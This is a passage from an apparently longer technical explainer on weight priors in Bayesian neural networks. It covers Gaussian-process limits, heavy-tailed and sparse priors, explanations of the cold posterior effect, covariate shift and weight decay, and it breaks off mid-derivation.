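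They had a similar difficulty generating artificial data from a small network with five inputs, ten units per layer and three classes. Unit-variance weights put all the outputs in one class. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the labels varied more but hardly depended on the inputs. They settled on fan-in scaling for the weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the biases.

A network can still predict well with a poor prior, because the log posterior contains the log prior only once but a likelihood term for every training image. Even so, when Wenzel and colleagues found that their networks predicted better with a cold posterior, which is more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, they considered the prior a possible cause.

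### Infinitely wide networks

The variance calculation follows one image at a time. To see why different images might get the same class, one needs the joint distribution of their scores. This becomes simple when the layers are very wide, as Neal showed in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Write one of the network's scores as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$, and the output weights $v_j$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2/H$. The bias $b$ is normal with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The argument, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, has three steps.

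1. Each hidden unit has its own weights, drawn independently from the same prior. For a fixed image, the $H$ terms of the sum are therefore independent and identically distributed.
2. Each term's variance is proportional to $1/H$, so the variance of the sum stays fixed as $H$ grows. By the central limit theorem, $f(x)$ becomes normal.
3. For several images, each hidden unit contributes a list of numbers, one per image. These lists are also independent and identically distributed, so the scores of the images become jointly normal.

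Joint normality at every finite set of inputs is the definition of a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, and its covariance function, or kernel, is

$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big].$$

The same argument extends to deep networks if we take the width of each layer to infinity in turn, starting with the first, because each layer's inputs are then independent Gaussian processes. Real networks have layers of comparable width, and at finite width the inputs to the second layer are neither exactly normal nor independent. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) prove in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the limit still holds when all the layers grow together, for any fixed number of layers and any nonlinearity that grows no faster than linearly.

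For ReLU layers without biases and with variance 2 divided by the fan-in, the kernel has a known formula. If $c_\ell$ is the correlation between two images' signals at layer $\ell$, then

$$c_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-c_\ell^2} + c_\ell\,(\pi - \arccos c_\ell)\Big].$$

If two images start with a correlation of zero, their correlation rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. At 0.95, the network will usually give both images the same top class. So weights with exactly the right variance can still produce a deep network that barely distinguishes between its inputs. These figures don't apply directly to ResNet-20, because it has skip connections and normalisation layers. The same tendency may still help explain why its draws favoured the same classes for all images, though not why they were so confident.

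### What the limit leaves out

The kernel depends on the architecture and the prior variances, and no training label can change it. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted score for a new image is

$$\bar f(x^*) = K_{*}\,\big(K + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} t,$$

where $t$ lists the training targets, $K$ holds the kernel values between training images, and $K_*$ holds those between the new image and the training images. The prediction is a weighted sum of the targets, with weights that come from similarities fixed in advance. Two photographs are equally similar whether the task is to tell cats from trucks or day from night.

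A finite network can learn features. If whiskers help to identify cats, the posterior can favour weights that make some hidden unit respond to whiskers. As the number of hidden units $H$ goes to infinity, each unit's share of the output variance, $1/H$, shrinks to zero. The network can then fit the data through tiny adjustments to all the units, so no single unit has to respond to whiskers. The cat score and the truck score also become independent, even though they use the same hidden units. Fortuin recalls that MacKay asked whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water", and Matthews and colleagues describe what is lost as hierarchical representation.

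In the early comparisons, losing learned features did little harm. Lee and colleagues tested the limiting Gaussian processes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using regression to predict the class labels as numbers. The best Gaussian processes were competitive with conventionally trained, fully connected networks and often beat them. The trained networks improved as they became wider. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with finite Bayesian networks, whose posteriors they sampled by Monte Carlo, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. Sampling took so much computation that they could test only small problems. Neither comparison shows that a deep convolutional classifier could do without learned features.

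### Finite width and heavy tails

At finite width the outputs are not exactly normal, and the departure increases with depth. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, prove that under independent Gaussian weights a unit $U$ in layer $\ell$ satisfies

$$P\big(|U| \ge u\big) \le \exp\!\big(-u^{2/\ell}/C\big)$$

for some positive constant $C$, and that no smaller tail is possible in general. The first layer has normal tails, the second has exponential ones, and those of later layers are heavier still. The two-weight network $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ already had this property, since the density of its slope fell off roughly exponentially. The theorem covers ReLU and similar nonlinearities, including in convolutional networks, but not bounded ones such as tanh.

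Under a Gaussian prior on the weights, a unit is normally distributed only given the outputs of the layer below. Its variance is proportional to the sum of squares of those outputs, which is itself random. Mixing normal distributions with different variances produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution, and each additional layer repeats the mixing.

How much this matters depends on the width. For ReLU layers of $n$ units without biases, one can work out the kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. For a normal distribution it is 3, and for the sum $g$ at a unit in layer $\ell$ it is

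$$3\Big(1+\frac{5}{n}\Big)^{\ell-1}.$$

At layer 20 this gives 12.5 for layers of 64 units, but only 3.3 for layers of 1,000. A network can therefore be close to the Gaussian process limit and still have heavy tails far from the centre. Vladimirova and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a 100-layer network that narrows from 1,000 units to 10. Over 100,000 draws of the weights, the first layer had a normal distribution and the last had an extremely flat one.

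They interpret the result as a hidden form of regularisation. A Gaussian prior penalises the squares of the weights, but the resulting penalty on a unit $u$ in layer $\ell$ is roughly $|u|^{2/\ell}$. This is an absolute-value penalty in the second layer, and it favours sparse activity more strongly in deeper layers. The interpretation is tentative because they derived the distribution of each unit separately, and the dependence between units remains unknown. A follow-up by Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, describes the tails more precisely.

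### Other priors on the weights

Most alternatives to the Gaussian allow for a few large weights among many small ones. The Laplace prior has density proportional to $\exp(-|w|/s)$, with a sharp peak at zero. It suits a modeller who thinks most connections are negligible, and its MAP estimate uses the lasso's absolute-value penalty. The Student-t prior suits a modeller who is unsure of the right scale. It arises when each weight is normal with an unknown variance that has its own prior. The table compares three priors with mean zero and variance 1.

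| Prior on each weight | Probability of an absolute value above 5 | Expected number in a million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00006% | 0.6 |
| Laplace | 0.085% | 850 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.32% | 3,200 |

The horseshoe prior gives each weight $w_i$ a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2\lambda_i^2$, where $\tau$ is a scale shared by all the weights and $\lambda_i$ is specific to one weight. Both scales have half-Cauchy priors, which are so heavy-tailed that they have no finite mean. In regression, the horseshoe prior shrinks each least-squares coefficient by some fraction between 0 and 1. In a standard case, the density of that fraction has the U shape that gives the prior its name, with about a fifth of the probability below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. The prior therefore assumes that a coefficient is either noise to remove or signal to keep.

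Other priors drop the assumption of independence. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and Fortuin describes priors that make neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter similar too. If the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter are independent with variance 1, the filter's response to a uniform patch and its response to a checkerboard of +1 and −1 both have variance 9. If every pair of weights instead has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 45 for the uniform patch and 5 for the checkerboard, so the filter tends to respond more strongly to smooth regions than to fine noise. A related proposal favours filters shaped like Gabor functions, which are striped patterns that detect edges. Unlike most weight priors, these encode knowledge about images. Researchers have also fitted correlations between weights to those of trained networks.

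Radial-directional priors treat the length and direction of the weight vector separately. In one version, the direction is uniformly distributed and the length is normally distributed, so the vector is not confined to a thin shell.

Changing only the shape of the distribution may achieve little in a wide network. Fortuin notes that a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as it widens, under any independent prior with finite variance. The kernel depends on the output weights only through their variance, so Laplace and normal output weights with the same variance give the same distribution over functions in the limit. Avoiding this requires a prior with infinite variance or dependence between the weights. With infinite variance, the limit is a stable process instead of a Gaussian process, and with dependent weights it can be a Gaussian process with a random kernel.

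### The Dirichlet scale mixture prior

A proposal from 2026 uses dependence to make weights compete. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the weight from input $k$ to hidden unit $j$ the prior

$$w_{jk} \sim \text{Normal}\big(0,\; \tau^2 \lambda_j^2\, \xi_{jk}\big), \qquad (\xi_{j1}, \dots, \xi_{jp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha).$$

Here the second argument of the normal distribution is its variance. The Dirichlet distribution produces positive fractions that sum to one, and these divide a total variance of $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$ among the $p$ incoming weights of each unit. A small $\alpha$ gives most of the variance to a few inputs. As $\alpha$ grows, the shares become equal, and with half-Cauchy scales the prior reduces to a form of the horseshoe. The prior encodes the belief that only a few of each unit's inputs matter and that some units are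 unnecessary.

The paper tests two versions on networks with one hidden layer of 16 units. The versions differ in how heavy the tails of $\lambda_j$ are. The Friedman data are artificial, and only five of the ten inputs affect the outcome. The abalone task is to predict a shellfish's age from its measurements. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data.

| Training data | Gaussian | Horseshoe | Dirichlet horseshoe | Dirichlet Student-t |
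|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 100 cases | 2.60 | 2.08 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Friedman, 500 cases | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Abalone, 10% of training set | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 2.70 |
| Abalone, full training set | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.96 |

With little data, the sparse priors clearly outperform the Gaussian, though no single one is best throughout. The Friedman problem suits them because half its inputs are irrelevant. With more data, the gap almost disappears. Herbert Lee's flat prior had an error of about 1.98 on abalone, using a different split of the data. On a breast cancer dataset, the three sparse priors each classified 110 of 114 test cases correctly, and the Gaussian classified 107 correctly.

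The Dirichlet priors have a clearer advantage when small weights are deleted after training. On the abalone data, the error under the Dirichlet horseshoe stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were gone, but under the Gaussian and the ordinary horseshoe it began to rise at 40 to 50%. The breast cancer experiment also tested slight changes to the inputs in the direction most likely to mislead the network. The predicted class was safe from changing in 76% of cases under the Dirichlet Student-t prior and in 58% under the Gaussian. How these priors behave in networks with millions of weights is still unknown, and according to the paper, finding out may require other sampling methods or much more computation.

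## How much does the choice of weight prior change predictions?

Replacing the Gaussian prior with another simple one, such as the Laplace, usually changes a classifier's predictions very little. Researchers learned this mainly while studying why Bayesian networks often predict better when their users depart from Bayes' rule. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior was the cause, and later experiments tested several other explanations.

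### Posterior temperature

The departure consists of raising the posterior to a power and rescaling it so that it still integrates to one:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, and $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a more concentrated "cold" posterior, and one above 1 gives a more spread-out "warm" posterior. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates at the MAP estimate.

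In the earlier example, three possible weight vectors have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. At $T = 1$ the prediction is 0.72. At $T = 0.5$ the posterior probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and the prediction rises to 0.80. At $T = 0.1$ the first vector has a probability of 0.99, and the prediction is 0.95, the same as the MAP network's.

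Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as repeating every training image ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Some researchers cool only the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior, this is equivalent to widening the prior to compensate and then cooling the whole posterior.

If the prior and the likelihood are correct and the computation is exact, no other temperature can give better predictions on average than $T = 1$. A cold posterior ($T < 1$) that consistently predicts better therefore points to a fault in at least one of the three.

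### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient sampler to sample the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under a standard normal prior. They measured accuracy and cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class (lower is better). At temperature $T = 1$, the Bayesian average did worse than a single conventionally trained network. Cooling below $T = 0.1$ clearly improved both measures, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the conventional network. Results were similar on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, where temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best.

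They knew of no published deep Bayesian network that predicted well at $T = 1$. Several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in two cases by accident.

To test the sampler, they generated labels from small networks drawn from the prior, so that $T = 1$ had to be the best temperature on average. It was, and the results agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On CIFAR-10, the effect persisted at every batch size from 32 to 256 and at prior variances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, although with the smallest variance the predictions were poor at every temperature. In fully connected networks, the effect was stronger with greater depth or width. Networks drawn from the prior had also favoured the same few classes for every image, and they concluded that the prior was probably involved, though perhaps not the only cause.

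### Curated labels

Aitchison, in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), blamed the likelihood. The people who compile image datasets often leave out pictures whose labels are in doubt. In Aitchison's model, $S$ people label each picture independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. Suppose there are three labellers and the choice is between cat and dog. A picture that each would call a cat with probability 0.9 has a 73% chance of getting in, and one that splits opinion evenly has a 25% chance. Each label in the dataset stands for $S$ matching labels, so its likelihood is proportional to

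$$p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This matches a likelihood cooled to $T = 1/S$ only approximately, because a full treatment would also account for the rejected pictures.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the idea by curating data artificially. They trained a network on part of a dataset. To simulate $S$ labellers, they then drew $S$ labels at random from the network's class probabilities for each remaining image, and kept only the images whose labels all matched. Curating the training set alone produced no cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did. A plausible reason is that a curated test set contains mostly easy images, on which a cold posterior's extra confidence does little harm.

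### Data augmentation

People who train image classifiers usually apply a random change, such as a flip or shift, to each image every time they use it. This complicates Bayesian inference because the likelihood has one factor for each of the $n$ original images. The altered copies add some information, so $n$ factors are too few, but the copies are not independent, so one factor per copy would be too many. A low temperature has the effect of repeating the data, so it might compensate for the undercounting.

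In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) turned augmentation off and sampled the posterior much more accurately. They used full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which computes every step from the whole training set, on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data and produced 720 sampled networks. At $T = 1$, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave 90.7% test accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a deep ensemble, which here averaged the predictions of 50 conventionally trained networks. On IMDB they tried six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy.

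They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. They also tried two ways of normalising the signals inside the network, batch normalisation and filter response normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ | Cross-entropy at $T = 1$ | Cross-entropy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
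| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped in both cases with augmentation and hurt in both cases without it. Noci and colleagues found the same dependence on augmentation for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This counts against curation as the main explanation, since both datasets are curated with or without augmentation.

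Augmentation probably isn't the whole explanation either. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites 2022 work in which Nabarro and colleagues showed that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Noci and colleagues also point to the IMDB result, because the likelihood in that experiment had no such complications. But that result is less secure, since Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code and got 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, compared with the original 81%.

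### A likelihood with too much noise

A model can also assume that the labels are noisier than they really are. In regression with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, cooling the likelihood of a target $t$ under a prediction $f$ gives

$$\Big[\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(t-f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big]^{1/T} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(t-f)^2}{2T\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The noise variance is now $T\sigma^2$. If the modeller assumed four times the true variance, $T = 1/4$ corrects the mistake. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam and colleagues (2020), who found a cold posterior effect of this kind in Gaussian process regression. The posterior in that setting has an exact formula, so a poor approximation can't cause the effect.

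This explanation overlaps with Aitchison's, because curated labels contain less noise than uncurated ones. Cheng and colleagues also list *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) among the papers that attribute the effect to a wrong likelihood.

### Errors from mean-field inference

Even with the right prior and likelihood, a poor approximation to the posterior can make cooling useful. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. Mean-field variational inference, which uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, underestimates uncertainty in the weights but tends to overestimate it in predictions on inputs like the training data.

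The reason is visible in a linear model with $P$ weights in which the $P$ inputs of every training example are equal to one another. The data then only provide information about the scaled sum $s = (w_1 + \dots + w_P)/\sqrt{P}$. Give each weight a prior variance of 1, so that $s$ also has variance 1, and suppose the data reduce the variance of $s$ to 1/101. The inverse of the exact posterior covariance is

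$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{100}{P}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The best-fitting independent Gaussians use only the diagonal of this matrix, which gives each weight a variance of $1/(1 + 100/P)$. Because they are independent, $s$ also has this variance.

| Number of weights | Exact variance of $s$ | Mean-field variance of $s$ | Temperature that corrects it |
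|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.911 | 0.011 |

With 1,024 weights, the data reduce the variance of $s$ by 99%, but the mean-field approximation reduces it by only 9% because it discards the off-diagonal entries, which contain most of the information. Cooling multiplies all the variances by $T$, so the right temperature corrects the variance of $s$.

No single temperature is right for every input, though. With two weights, the prediction at an input with $x_1 = -x_2$ depends only on the difference between the weights, which the data do not constrain. The exact variance in that direction is 1, and the mean-field variance is already too small at 0.0196, so cooling increases the error.

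For linear regression with an isotropic Gaussian prior, Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact variance. On real regression datasets, the best temperature was below 1 for test points resembling the training data and higher, often above 1, for points unlike it. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. A network with layers of 512 units had much wider error bands than one with layers of 16 when both were fitted to data from a sine curve.

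### Smaller training sets

Noci and colleagues also tested the prior more directly. The prior has more influence when there are fewer training images, so a bad prior should produce a stronger cold posterior effect on a small training set. If curation causes the effect instead, the best temperature should be the same for every random subset of a dataset, since the labelling process was the same.

Noci and colleagues trained on subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images and no augmentation. On the full training set, $T = 1$ had been close to optimal. On the subsets, cold posteriors ($T < 1$) did better, and their advantage grew as the subsets shrank. Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the prior is at fault. They gave every run the same number of gradient steps, but acknowledge that they can't rule out inaccurate sampling as a cause.

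They also tried a toy problem with two clusters of points in a plane, which a straight line separates best. The network's boundary between the classes was more complicated at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.01$. This suggests that the Gaussian prior may give too much probability to complicated functions, although they tested the idea only on this toy problem. Since curation, augmentation and small datasets could each produce the effect alone, they do not expect a simple fix.

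### Four prior families and seven inference methods

If the prior were the main cause of the cold posterior effect, replacing it should change the effect across different inference methods. Cheng and colleagues tested this on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, including a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10.

They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors. The Cauchy has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. For each combination of dataset, prior and inference method, they lowered the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ and trained with three random seeds at each temperature. They left out data augmentation, and used conventional training with weight decay as a baseline. The design is incomplete because the software supported the Laplace approximation for only some of the priors.

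Two of the seven inference methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, are mean-field methods that differ in how they optimise the means and variances. A third, the linearised Laplace approximation, treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the weights near the MAP estimate. The other four are particle methods, which train several networks at once, moving them towards high posterior density while pushing them apart. Stein variational gradient descent and Wasserstein gradient descent push the networks' weights apart, and their function-space versions push the networks' predictions apart.

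| Inference method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | pronounced | weakest, even at the best temperature |
| Linearised Laplace | varied | low accuracy and poor calibration, but good log-likelihood |
| Stein and Wasserstein gradient descent | weak | often as good as conventional training or better |
| Function-space versions of these two | slight, but clearer than in weight space | often as good as conventional training or better |

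Within each dataset and inference method, the accuracy curves for the different priors overlapped heavily, and no prior was consistently best. Three measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities gave much the same result. The priors differed somewhat in a few cases, such as Wasserstein gradient descent on FashionMNIST, but much less than the inference methods did. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then spend effort choosing between simple priors.

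Izmailov and colleagues, who sampled much more accurately, also found small differences. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.9% with a logistic prior (which has heavier tails than a Gaussian), 86.6% with a Gaussian and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians. On CIFAR-10, changing the variance of a Gaussian prior between 1/40 and 1 had only a modest effect, and every setting beat conventional training. They tentatively suggest that a wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions, and that once the class probabilities are close to 0 or 1, widening the prior further changes little. The average over the networks can still be well calibrated, because different networks are confident about different answers.

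Theory partly predicts the weak effect of the prior's shape. In the infinite-width limit, only the variance of the output weights matters, as long as it is finite. All four priors in the 2026 experiment also treated the weights as independent and centred them on zero. Switching between them could not correct a fault they shared, so the result does not contradict the evidence from the SVHN subsets.

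Cheng and colleagues stress that they haven't shown priors to be unimportant. They kept the scale of each prior fixed and tested only simple families. Priors that have more structure or are learned from data might behave differently. Their tuning budget was small, and they chose settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured correct classifications over good probabilities. The inference method may also hide the prior's influence. Earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors could help when a sampler computed the posterior, but made little difference with mean-field inference.

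### Why single weights keep their prior distribution

Izmailov and colleagues noticed that most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior, even though the networks predicted well. Kobialka and colleagues attribute this to the many directions in weight space along which the training data provide no information.

Take a weight vector that fits the data well, and approximate the network's outputs near it by linear functions of the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the training outputs, with one column per weight. Under the isotropic Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the posterior is then approximately Gaussian, and the inverse of its covariance is

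$$H = J^\top \Upsilon J + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I.$$

The matrix $\Upsilon$ describes how sharply the likelihood responds to changes in the outputs. For normal noise it is the identity matrix divided by the noise variance. Now take a direction $v$ of length one with $Jv = 0$. Moving the weights a little in this direction leaves the training outputs unchanged, so the first term of $H$ contributes nothing:

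$$Hv = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H^{-1}v = \tau^2 v \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top H^{-1} v = \tau^2.$$

The posterior variance along $v$ equals the prior variance. The same holds for every combination of such flat directions, so the posterior covariance within their span equals the prior covariance, $\tau^2 I$.

In a large network, most directions are flat. A training set of 50,000 images with ten classes can constrain at most 450,000 directions, so if the network has 10 million weights, at least 95.5% of its directions are flat. The total variance is the same whether it is summed over the individual weights or over any complete set of perpendicular directions, so the weights keep, on average, at least 95.5% of their prior variance.

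The posterior still reflects the data. In the linear model with 1,024 weights, the exact posterior variance of each weight is 0.999, almost the same as the prior variance of 1, but the variance of $s$, which determines the prediction, falls to 1/101. The correlation between any two weights is only about −0.001, but there are more than 500,000 pairs, and their correlations together greatly reduce the variance of the sum.

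Kobialka and colleagues derive a similar result for a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\,x$. Given that the slope is $b$, every weight has mean zero and, when $M$ is large, a variance close to its prior value. The covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is $b/M$. These small covariances sum to $b$, so they contain everything learned from the data about the slope.

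Their experiments on real data fit this account. In networks with four hidden layers, the weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The sampled weights remained correlated in intricate ways, and there was no sign that the networks were ignoring the data. Wide networks can ignore the data under mean-field inference, which also cannot represent correlations between weights. The derivation above holds only near one weight vector that fits the data well. Most of the theory concerns fully connected ReLU networks, though the experiments suggest the same effects occur in convolutional and residual networks.

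### When the test images change

A flat direction is harmless as long as moving along it doesn't change the predictions for new images either. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, show what can happen when the new images differ from the training images. In MNIST the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. Let $w_k$ be a first-layer weight attached to such a pixel, and $w_{-k}$ all the other weights. In training, $w_k$ only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the rest, then

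$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})\,p(w_k),$$

and the posterior of $w_k$ is exactly its prior, however many digits are in the training set.

The MAP estimate sets $w_k$ to zero, where a Gaussian prior has its highest density, so the pixel has no effect. But each network sampled from the posterior has a random value for $w_k$. Suppose that 100 of these pixels take the value 0.5 in a corrupted test image. The sum at each first-layer unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} \times \tau = 5\tau$, and the later layers were not trained on inputs with such changes. Averaging over many networks does not remove the problem, because the corruption affects all of them.

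Any linear dependency among the pixels can cause the same problem. If a fixed combination of pixel values $c^\top x$ is zero for every training image, adding a multiple of $c$ to a unit's incoming weights does not change the network's outputs on those images. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the weights therefore keep their prior distribution along $c$, and their values in that direction affect predictions on test images where $c^\top x$ is not zero.

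Bayesian networks can lose much of their accuracy when test images are corrupted. A Bayesian ResNet-20, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it reached only 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network. Izmailov and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and added fog or extra brightness to the test digits. A Bayesian network with a Laplace prior was no more accurate than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Student-t priors did not solve the problem either. Cooling the Gaussian posterior to $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

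They propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a low variance in directions perpendicular to the training data. For MNIST, this keeps the weights attached to the corner pixels small in every sampled network. Another prior constrains the sum of the weights, to protect against corruptions that change the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a first-layer unit's input by that constant times the sum of its incoming weights, so a sum near zero keeps the change small. Both priors made Bayesian networks more robust to changes in the test images. Unlike a switch from Gaussian to Laplace, they express the defensible belief that image features which never varied in training should have little influence on the predicted class.

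## Is weight decay a prior?

Most people who train image classifiers use weight decay, although few sample from a posterior. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that it may be the most widely used way to regularise a model, that is, to keep it from overfitting. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is exactly equivalent to MAP estimation with an isotropic Gaussian prior. Modern networks and optimisers break the assumptions behind this result, and experiments suggest that weight decay helps largely for other reasons.

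### From a penalty to a prior

Training with an L2 penalty minimises the average loss over $N$ training images plus a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the average loss on a batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, one step of gradient descent gives

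$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + c\,w) = (1-\eta c)\,w - \eta\, g.$$

The factor $1-\eta c$ is the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.0005$, each step removes 0.005% of every weight.

Multiplying the penalised loss by $N$ does not move its minimum, so the same weights minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w) + \frac{Nc}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Under an isotropic Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant, the same sum of losses plus $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\tau^2$. The two expressions agree when

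$$\tau^2 = \frac{1}{Nc}.$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $c = 0.0005$, $Nc$ is 25, so the prior variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. (Some software omits the factor ½ in the penalty, which halves the variance.)

The formula contains $N$, which is awkward because a prior is supposed to be set before the data arrive. Someone who collects 500,000 images and keeps $c$ at 0.0005 has narrowed the prior to a standard deviation of 0.063. To keep it at 0.2, they would have to make $c$ ten times smaller. In practice, people rarely choose $c$ this way. They try several values and keep the one that does best on validation data, as *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends, so the data help to choose the supposed prior.

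Few people would defend the resulting prior after seeing draws from it. In the convolutional layers with 576 inputs per unit, where a standard deviation of 0.059 kept the signal stable, one of 0.2 multiplies the signal's second moment by about 40 billion over ten layers. Without normalisation, almost every classifier drawn from this prior would therefore give one class a probability close to 1. The same weight decay can still help in training, because the MAP estimate is a single point and need not resemble a typical draw.

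The MAP estimate also depends on the coordinates, as the network with two weights showed, and training often stops before reaching it. For a weight that the data do not constrain, the MAP estimate is zero. At the settings above, such a weight takes about 13,900 steps to lose half its value, which is 35 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

### Layers with normalisation

Batch normalisation takes the input to each unit, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. If all the weights into the unit double, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the normalised value stays the same. The length of the unit's incoming weight vector therefore has no effect on the function, except through a tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero.

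This undermines the reading of weight decay as a prior in two ways. First, shrinking these weights brings their penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction, so the penalised loss has no minimum and there is no MAP estimate. Second, only the direction of the weight vector affects the predictions, and an isotropic Gaussian prior makes that direction uniformly distributed whatever its variance. All such priors therefore imply the same distribution over functions, so if decay acted on these weights only as a prior, changing $c$ would make no difference.

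It does make a difference, and van Laarhoven explained why in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017). Decay changes the length of the weight vector, and the length determines how far each training step turns it. Suppose the gradient has length $G$ when the weight vector has length one. At length $\lVert w\rVert$ the gradient is $G/\lVert w\rVert$, because a longer vector has to move further for the same change of direction. The step then moves the vector by $\eta G/\lVert w\rVert$, which turns it through an angle of about $\eta G/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The effective learning rate is thus

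$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

and halving the weights quadruples it.

Moving along $w$ does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras' theorem, every step without decay makes the vector longer, and the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, the length settles where shrinkage and growth cancel:

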